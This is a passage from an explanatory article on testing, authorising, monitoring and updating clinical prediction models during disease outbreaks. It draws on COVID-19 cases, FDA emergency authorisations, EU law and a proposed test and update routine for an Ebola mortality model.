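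Before ward clinicians saw any scores, medical students and doctors reviewed patients' records, including those of 30 patients whom the model had marked green (low risk). They judged the green score sensible in 23 cases, because the treating team already regarded the patient as low-risk or was beginning to consider discharge. On average, the score came about a day before the team acted. Most of the remaining patients had a problem unrelated to COVID-19, such as an untreated dental abscess, which the model could not detect. The review took little time, and an AUROC would not have revealed this limit.

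The score went live on 15 May 2020 and updated every 30 minutes. In the first ten days it generated 109,913 predictions for 445 patients. The AUROC was 0.868, and 93% of green predictions were followed by a favourable outcome. The published confidence interval around the AUROC is only 0.001 wide, apparently because the calculation treats each prediction as independent, even though a patient in hospital for a week contributes more than 300. Counting each patient once gives an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.90.

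The next stage was a randomised trial, which Major and colleagues published in 2022 as *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge*. The software showed or hid the score according to each patient's identification number, so randomisation took no effort from the staff. By early December 2020 the trial had 1,010 patients. Patients whose doctors could see the score did not leave hospital detectably sooner than the others. Deaths, discharges to hospice care and returns to hospital were also similar, so the score appeared safe.

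A good prediction can fail to help for several reasons, most of which are plausible here. The review had already suggested that doctors often knew green patients were doing well. The software displayed the score but did not prompt anyone to act on it. The same doctors treated both groups, so what they learned from visible scores may have influenced their care of the other patients. By mid-May the first surge in New York had passed, ending the bed shortage that had justified the model. The trial did not record what doctors did in response to a score, so its results cannot separate these explanations. A supervised phase with a few clinicians, recording each decision and the reason for it, would have helped to distinguish them.

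Most outbreak models will never be tested in a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths. Detecting a fall in Ebola mortality from 50% to 45% with the usual statistical power takes about 3,100 patients. A trial can be much smaller if it measures something closer to the decision the model informs, such as the time until a high-risk patient gets intravenous fluids. If the model does not change that outcome, the hospital should switch it off, because staff are entering data and reading scores without any benefit to patients.

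### A detector with no cases to detect

Some models monitor for diseases that have not yet arrived. *How can pneumonia of unknown cause be found earlier?* (Liu Changrong, 2026), an article in *China Youth Daily*, describes such a system in Shanghai. Software in more than 400 of the city's medical institutions scans patient records for more than 20 kinds of warning sign, including clusters in a family or workplace and travel from an affected area. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the doctor and the disease control authorities. Laboratory staff have a first result on the pathogen within 24 hours, and the initial investigation takes three days on average.

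Between October 2025 and September 2026 the system identified over 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged about 1,700 of them. Investigators ruled out pneumonia of unknown cause in every flagged case, so the false alarm rate was about one in 130 pneumonia cases, or five a day. Staff can keep up with that workload in a city of some 25 million people.

The results do not measure sensitivity, because there were no known infections to flag. A system that flagged 1,700 patients at random would have produced the same results. No outbreak emerged from the roughly 218,000 cases that the model did not flag, so it probably did not miss a large cluster, but it could have missed an isolated infection that did not spread.

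The first of two partial solutions is to plant simulated cases in the data and count how many the system finds. If it finds all of 60 planted cases, its sensitivity for cases like those is probably above 95%, but this estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of case. Liu gives the example of relatives at one address who go to different hospitals with different symptoms. Planting such a family would only confirm that the software does what its designers had in mind. People who have not seen the list of warning signs should write the cases and include some awkward ones, such as a lone traveller who gives a false address.

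The other is to use a stand-in disease. Staff can take past patients with a rare pneumonia, such as psittacosis (caught from birds) or Legionnaires' disease, delete the laboratory diagnosis and see whether the system flags them. They can also replay the records of real outbreaks, such as the H7N9 bird flu that infected people in Shanghai in 2013. Both tests use real records, with their gaps and mistakes. But the designers knew about H7N9 when they chose the warning signs, much as GPT-4 had already been trained on text about COVID-19, and the next disease may not behave like any of these. Tay and colleagues trained and tested on the same disease, so their test covers only a change of place and year, though they suggest that the result bodes well for future infections.

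False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases, because a team can count them before the first case exists. Patients seen before a disease emerged are certain negatives, and CURIAL's developers relied on this for their training data. An Ebola centre could test a model on fever patients from the year before an outbreak to see how many it would have isolated unnecessarily. The centre would have to wait for the first confirmed patients to learn how many cases the model would miss.

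### What the checklists add

Three checklists cover different parts of this work. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, from how patients entered the study to whether others can obtain the code. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives people judging a model 16 questions about how the developers built it and 18 about how they tested it. It updates the checklist Wynants and colleagues used when they rated most COVID-19 models as having a high risk of bias. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. Its items include details that accuracy studies leave out, such as how users learned the system, when they overrode it and what errors occurred.

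These checklists are most useful before data collection. A team that goes through PROBAST+AI at that stage has to ask whether each predictor will be available when a doctor needs the prediction, and asking this would have caught the fault in the Wuhan rule. Once the data are collected, the team can only use the checklist to identify such faults. A paper can also meet every reporting requirement in TRIPOD+AI even if its model predicts worse than age alone.

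### A test plan for a new outbreak

The stages can overlap in an emergency. On the day it has a formula, a team can start storing predictions at every treatment centre, hidden from clinicians. Comparing these predictions with outcomes as they arrive tests the model on later patients and at other centres at the same time. Only the stages in which clinicians see the predictions have to wait.

The plan below is for a model that predicts death within 30 days of admission to an Ebola centre, such as the age-and-Ct model from West Africa with a new intercept. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, but the team should set its own with the clinicians who will use the model, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, after months of work on the model, the team will find reasons to accept whatever results it gets.

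| When | What the team does | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first confirmed case | Runs the software on old Ebola records and on invented ones with deliberate errors | It rejects the errors and gives a prediction within minutes | Nurses cannot enter the data during a normal shift |
| From the first admissions | Stores a hidden prediction for every patient at every centre, along with age, Ct and the laboratory's name | Nine patients in ten have a prediction before the doctor decides on their care | Measurements are missing or come too late |
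| At about 400 patients with 30 days of follow-up | Compares the model with age alone and Ct alone, then corrects the intercept and checks it on the next patients | It ranks patients better than either, and deaths are within 10% of the number predicted | Age or Ct does as well, in which case the centres use that |
| As soon as a second province has enough outcomes | Repeats the comparison there, and separately for children | A new intercept or threshold is enough | The ranking fails, in which case that province does not use the model |
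| Next two to four weeks, with permission from the health authorities | Has five to ten clinicians at one centre write down their own judgement, then see the prediction, then decide | Decisions change for reasons that a senior doctor finds sound | A prediction contributes to serious harm, or no decision changes |
| After that | Shows the prediction for a random half of patients and records the time to treatment, deaths and staff time | High-risk patients get care sooner and nobody else does worse | Nothing improves, in which case the team removes the display |

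## Authorising, monitoring and updating the model

In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the model's predictions, so they can neither harm nor help patients. Before clinicians can act on the predictions, the maker usually needs a regulator's permission, because American and European law treat most such software as a medical device. Ordinary approval requires evidence that nobody has in the first months of an outbreak, so both legal systems allow exceptions.

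### Emergency authorisation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue an emergency use authorisation once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it, as the secretary did for medical devices on 24 March 2020. In September 2020 the FDA authorised COViage, a program that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate (FDA, 2020). The agency had to conclude that the disease can be life-threatening, that no adequate approved alternative was available, and that it was reasonable to believe COViage "may be effective" and would do more good than harm. This standard is lower than the one for ordinary approval. The agency also waived its usual rules on manufacturing quality.

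Two other machine-learning products went through the same process. The figures below come from FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), its *COViage Instructions for Use* and its letter authorising the Tiger Tech monitor (2021). Where a cell has two figures for CLEWICU or COViage, the first is for needing a ventilator and the second is for needing drugs to support the circulation.

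| | CLEWICU | COViage | Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 26 May 2020 | 24 September 2020 | 19 March 2021 |
| Used on | Adults in intensive care | Adult inpatients with confirmed COVID-19 | People over 5 with no symptoms or fever |
| Inputs | Vital signs, nursing notes, drugs, blood tests | Age, sex, five vital signs | Pulse signals from an armband |
| Test patients | Two hospitals, none with COVID-19 | Three hospitals, all with COVID-19 | 467 in a hospital (69 infected), 419 in a school (7 infected) |
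| Sensitivity | 54%, 57% | 72%, 71% | 99% in the hospital, 100% in the school |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 5%, 18% | 19%, 20% | 76% in the hospital, 100% in the school |

CLEWICU's developers trained it on patients from 2006 to 2017 and tested it on patients admitted between December 2019 and March 2020. For each correct warning that a patient would need a ventilator within eight hours, it gave about 20 false ones. At the time of the authorisation, MedTech Dive reported that 5.5% of these warnings were correct. The company asked to correct its test results on 2 June, and the figure in the later fact sheet is 4.7%. FDA (2020) approved the corrected tables on 30 June, four weeks after the request.

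COViage was tested on patients with COVID-19, but the test was small. The widths of its published confidence intervals imply that 24 of 165 patients needed drugs to support their circulation and that 25 of 186 needed a ventilator. For the circulation drugs, the program correctly flagged 17 of the 24 patients and raised 66 false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, its net benefit is (17 − 66/4)/165, or 0.003, barely above the zero from flagging nobody. COViage does not use oxygen saturation, which on its own did as well as any model in London, and the published documents do not compare the two.

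FDA's *Emergency Use of the COViage System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) lists over-reliance and delayed treatment among the risks. The agency considers the risk of missing a patient low because the program gives no negative alerts. But the program labels every patient below its threshold "Not High Risk" and calculates that label only once during the stay. Seven of the 24 patients who went on to need drugs to support their circulation had that label.

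The Tiger Tech armband looks far more accurate, but detecting seven infected people out of seven is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 59%. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common the infection is. If the armband were as accurate in the school as in the hospital, only about 23% of its alarms in the school would be correct. FDA therefore required the company to follow up 100 consecutive people with a positive result and 1,000 with a negative one, using same-day laboratory tests, within a year of starting distribution. FDA required COViage's maker to report harm to patients but not to do a follow-up study.

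The agency was more lenient with software that reads X-rays and scans. In April 2020 it announced that it would not object if makers of already cleared imaging products made limited changes to them, including to their stated uses, without a new application, provided this created no undue risk. It did not check the evidence for these changes beforehand. Relaxing review for this software was risky because many COVID-19 X-ray models had learned to recognise where an image came from.

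FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* states that pandemic policies of this kind are no longer in effect and that the remaining emergency authorisations for COVID-19 devices end on 26 December 2026. Companies that have already applied for ordinary approval may continue distributing their products while they wait for a decision. CLEW Medical took the ordinary route early for half of its product, the circulation model, which Brusco (2021) reports had gained clearance by February 2021.

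### European exceptions

Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority permit a device that has not gone through the usual assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or of patients. The permission is valid only in that country, although the European Commission can extend it across the EU for a limited time. Article 59 sets no standard of evidence, so each authority decides how much evidence to require.

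Article 46 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems. A national authority can allow such a system to be used for a limited time, for example to protect life and health, while its maker completes the assessment. But only the exceptions in the device law apply to AI in medical devices, so a hospital that wants to use a model for a new disease would normally rely on Article 59 of that law.

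In late 2026 Article 46 has little practical effect, because the duties it would lift do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (CMS). From then on, device makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules, which MedTech Europe, the industry's association, had hoped to avoid. This may still change, because the Commission has proposed revising the device rules to make them the main framework for AI devices (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026).

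### Should models have a route like the one for tests?

WHO listed the first molecular test for Bundibugyo virus on 2 July, 46 days after it declared an international emergency. WHO's Emergency Use Listing covers vaccines, treatments and laboratory tests, but has no category for prediction models. Tests are also easier to evaluate quickly than models. A laboratory can dilute a sample to find the smallest amount of virus a test detects, and check for false positives on related viruses. The results mostly hold in another country if the virus has not changed. A model's accuracy depends on who the patients are and how staff treat them, so reviewers cannot establish it from laboratory samples.

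The argument for a fast route is that people fall ill while reviewers work. Between 1 July and 26 August, the DRC confirmed about 4,300 new cases. If a model would have saved one patient in 100, about 43 more people would have died because of an eight-week review over that period. Without a fast route, hospitals may also use untested models, as dozens of American hospitals did with the Epic index, and nobody then collects the results in one place. Preparing in advance, as Nuzzo recommends for tests, would shorten the review of a model too.

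But a model that diverted care from patients who needed it, causing one extra death per 100 patients, would also have led to about 43 deaths. Wynants and colleagues rated only 5% of the COVID-19 prognostic entries they reviewed as having a low risk of bias, so a regulator that authorises models quickly should expect most of them to perform worse than they appear to. The harm is also difficult to detect, because staff may attribute the death of a patient labelled low-risk to the disease, whereas a second laboratory test can expose a wrong test result.

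Withdrawing a model is hard too. Staff get used to it and may stop making the judgement it replaced. Once every doctor sees the predictions, no comparison group remains to show whether patients would do better without them. Authorisations can also remain in place after an emergency ends. CLEWICU, COViage and the Tiger Tech armband were all still on FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* list in August 2023, three months after the public health emergency expired.

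A fast route to authorisation seems worth having if the regulator requires more than the FDA did for COViage. The maker should have to show that the model beats age, viral load and existing scores. During the review, the maker can run the model silently in local hospitals, which gives the reviewer evidence from the relevant patients without adding delay. Authorisation should require the maker to publish the formula and run a follow-up study like Tiger Tech's, and should expire after perhaps six months unless the maker reports the results.

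### What changes after release

A model can become inaccurate after authorisation, even if the authorisation was justified. One cause is dataset shift, a change in the patients, disease, care or measurements between the training data and the model's use. The effects on discrimination and calibration depend on the type of change.

| Change | Ranking of patients (AUROC) | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
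| A milder variant, or a better treatment for everyone | About the same | Too high for everyone |
| Vaccination, if the model has no data on it | Worse, because vaccinated and unvaccinated patients look alike | Too high for the vaccinated |
| Testing everyone who is admitted, for any reason | Often better, because very mild cases are easy to pick out | Often too high for patients who came in for something else |
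| A narrower mix, such as only the elderly | Worse, even if every predicted risk is right | Can stay right |
| Extra care for patients the model flags | Worse | Too high for flagged patients |

The last row can mislead a team. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 50% risk of death, staff give them extra care because of it, and 30 die. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If the team lowers the prediction to 30%, and staff reserve extra care for patients above 40%, similar patients no longer get it and 50 of the next 100 die. The team can avoid this by recording who received extra care and by continuing to hide the prediction for a random share of patients, as New York University did in its trial. If it hides the prediction for only one patient in ten, though, it will need a long time to record enough deaths for a comparison.

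### Blood tests in Linz

A diagnostic model can lose much of its ability to rank patients within a year. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, used routine blood tests from a hospital in Linz, Austria, to predict whether a patient had COVID-19. They had 1,037 infected patients from 2020 and about 79,000 uninfected ones, most of them from 2019, before the virus reached Austria. They trained six kinds of model and tested each in three ways. These are the AUROCs for the best model in each test and for the best single blood value:

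| Test patients | Best model | Best single value |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everyone, including patients from 2019 | 0.965 | 0.67 |
| A random sample of patients who had a COVID-19 test in 2020 | 0.917 | 0.68 |
| Everyone tested in November and December, after training on earlier patients only | 0.814 | 0.66 |

All six models got worse at each step. The first drop occurred mainly because the patients were harder to tell apart, not because time had passed. Doctors ordered COVID-19 tests for people who already seemed to have the disease, and separating positive from negative cases in that group is harder than separating COVID-19 patients from people who had a blood test in 2019. Many published models were evaluated only on the easier task.

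The second drop is partly due to change over time and probably also to a smaller training set. Only 291 of the infected patients came before November, so the model in the last row was trained on fewer than 300, compared with about 600 for the model in the row above. The paper does not separate the two causes. Either way, a hospital that built the model in October would have had the weaker one that winter.

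About 4% of tested patients were infected in March to October, compared with 30% in the last two months. This rise does not affect the AUROC, but it makes the model badly calibrated. The odds of infection rose about 8.5-fold, so if nothing else had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% from a model calibrated on the earlier period would have had an actual risk of about 49%.

Roland and colleagues also simulated a hospital that tests its model on one month's patients and uses it the next month. In most months from June to December, the AUROC was lower in use than in the previous month's test, and in December the two differed by more than chance would explain. Retraining often and giving recent patients more weight improved the predictions.

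The performance of their models of death among infected patients declined less. The best had an AUROC of 0.88 in cross-validation and 0.86 on patients from November and December, and one of the six models improved slightly. *Development and validation of a dynamic 48-hour in-hospital mortality risk stratification* reports a similar drop at a British hospital, from 0.90 among first-wave patients to 0.86 in the second wave. Mortality models probably decline less because diagnostic models have to separate infected patients from whoever else is in the hospital, and that group changes with the season and the testing rules, whereas old age and failing kidneys remain dangerous throughout.

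### Automatic updates in New York

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) trained a six-predictor model of death within 28 days on 7,346 patients admitted to 11 New York hospitals before 23 April 2020. They then applied it to 25,677 patients admitted to those hospitals and one other up to April 2022. Over those two years of the pandemic, the model's ranking of patients by risk remained accurate, but the risks it predicted became inaccurate.

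The AUROC barely changed, from 0.772 in the first external test to 0.758 in the later patients. But the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this comes from a 12-point fall in mortality, from 23% of patients in the early months to 11% later.

To correct the model automatically, Levy and colleagues simulated a program that looks at the most recent 2,000 patients with complete follow-up, moves forward 500 patients at a time, and updates the model whenever the average gap exceeds three points. They compared several kinds of update:

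| Update | AUROC | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 11.9 |
| Intercept only | 0.753 | 2.1 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 1.6 |
| All weights | 0.749 | 1.4 |
| New choice of predictors and all weights | 0.758 | 1.9 |

Adjusting a single number removed more than four fifths of the error. Logistic regression and boosted trees gave similar results, so a more complex model did not avoid the problem. Without updates, the models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, so a doctor would have done better to ignore them. The updated models had a positive net benefit over most of that range and stayed well calibrated across the periods of the three main variants, for men and women, and for different ethnic groups.

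The researchers replayed old records, so the study cannot show how doctors would have reacted to a model whose predictions changed every few weeks. They also appear to have chosen the window and the three-point trigger on the same patients, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The system is also slow, because 2,000 patients took about eight weeks to arrive on average, and the last outcomes were not known for another four weeks. It took longer between waves.

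A smaller hospital cannot simply copy the settings. Among 2,000 patients with an 11% death rate, the observed rate typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so a three-point gap is a real change. Among 200 patients, it varies by about 2.2 points, so updating at a three-point gap would mean changing a good model at least one time in six.

### An update routine for an Ebola centre

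Some checks don't need outcome data, so a team can make them every week: how many patients had a prediction in time, how many measurements were missing, the average predicted risk, the share of patients flagged, and the average Ct at each laboratory. A sudden jump is usually due to a new form, machine or test kit, and the team should rule that out before changing the model.

Once patients have 30 days of follow-up, the team compares deaths with predictions. If the centres admitted 60 patients in a week with an average predicted risk of 45%, the team should expect 27 deaths, though chance alone could plausibly produce anything from 20 to 34. A weekly check against this range will give two or three false alarms a year, so the team should act only when deaths are above the range, or below it, two weeks in a row. The AUROC is too noisy when calculated on one week's patients, so the team should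 calculate it on the last 400.

| What the team sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| One laboratory's Ct values jump | Hides predictions that use them until it has checked the test, then gives that laboratory its own intercept if necessary |
| Too many or too few deaths two weeks running, with the ranking unchanged | Resets the intercept on the most recent patients |
| Predictions wrong in different directions for low-risk and high-risk patients | Resets the intercept and slope, with at least 400 patients |
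| The AUROC falls and stays down, although the same predictors can still rank patients after refitting | Refits all the weights on as many patients as a new model needs, and starts again with a silent trial |
| Age or Ct alone ranks patients as well, or no decision depends on the prediction any more | Retires the model |

The number of patients needed to estimate a new intercept depends on how wrong the old one is. With 100 patients, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. If mortality has fallen from 45% to 20%, the team should make a rough correction using those 100 immediately and refine it later, because waiting for 385 patients would leave the predictions about 25 points too high for several more weeks.

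Treatment could cause a shift like this for Bundibugyo. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* lists two antibody treatments and the antiviral remdesivir among the candidates for trials. If one works for all patients, a new intercept is enough. If it works mainly for patients with little virus in their blood, their risks will fall while those of the sickest stay high, and the team will also need a new slope.

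When a team retires a model, it should tell staff the date and what to use instead, remove the prediction from screens and paper forms, and keep the formula and stored predictions in case the disease returns. It should also retire any model that nobody has time to monitor.

### Changes approved in advance

This routine can fail if a regulator has to approve every update. COViage's maker needed the FDA's permission to make any change to the authorised product, and hospitals could not adjust its thresholds themselves. If a change to an Ebola model took as long as the correction to CLEWICU's label, the number of patients could double in the meantime, as the DRC's confirmed cases did between mid-June and mid-July.

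Since December 2022, American law has let makers of devices on the ordinary route submit a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the possible harms. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require another one. A regulator could also ask for such a plan in an emergency authorisation.

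Levy and colleagues' rules are precise enough for a plan of this kind because they specify the window, the trigger and the type of update in advance. For a model of Ebola deaths, a plan could allow changes to the intercept and slope only, using only patients with 30 days of follow-up. The old version would keep running without its predictions being shown, and the new one would stay in use only if it predicted the number of deaths among the next 200 patients more accurately. Adding a predictor, extending the model to children or using it for a different decision would need a new review.

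The plan should also limit the size of automatic changes, for example to a doubling or halving of the odds, and require a person to review anything larger. Automatically resetting a model from Mangina's death rate of 46.5% to the misleading 69% in the Congolese records of late June would have multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The limit would have blocked that change until somebody had looked at the missing recoveries.
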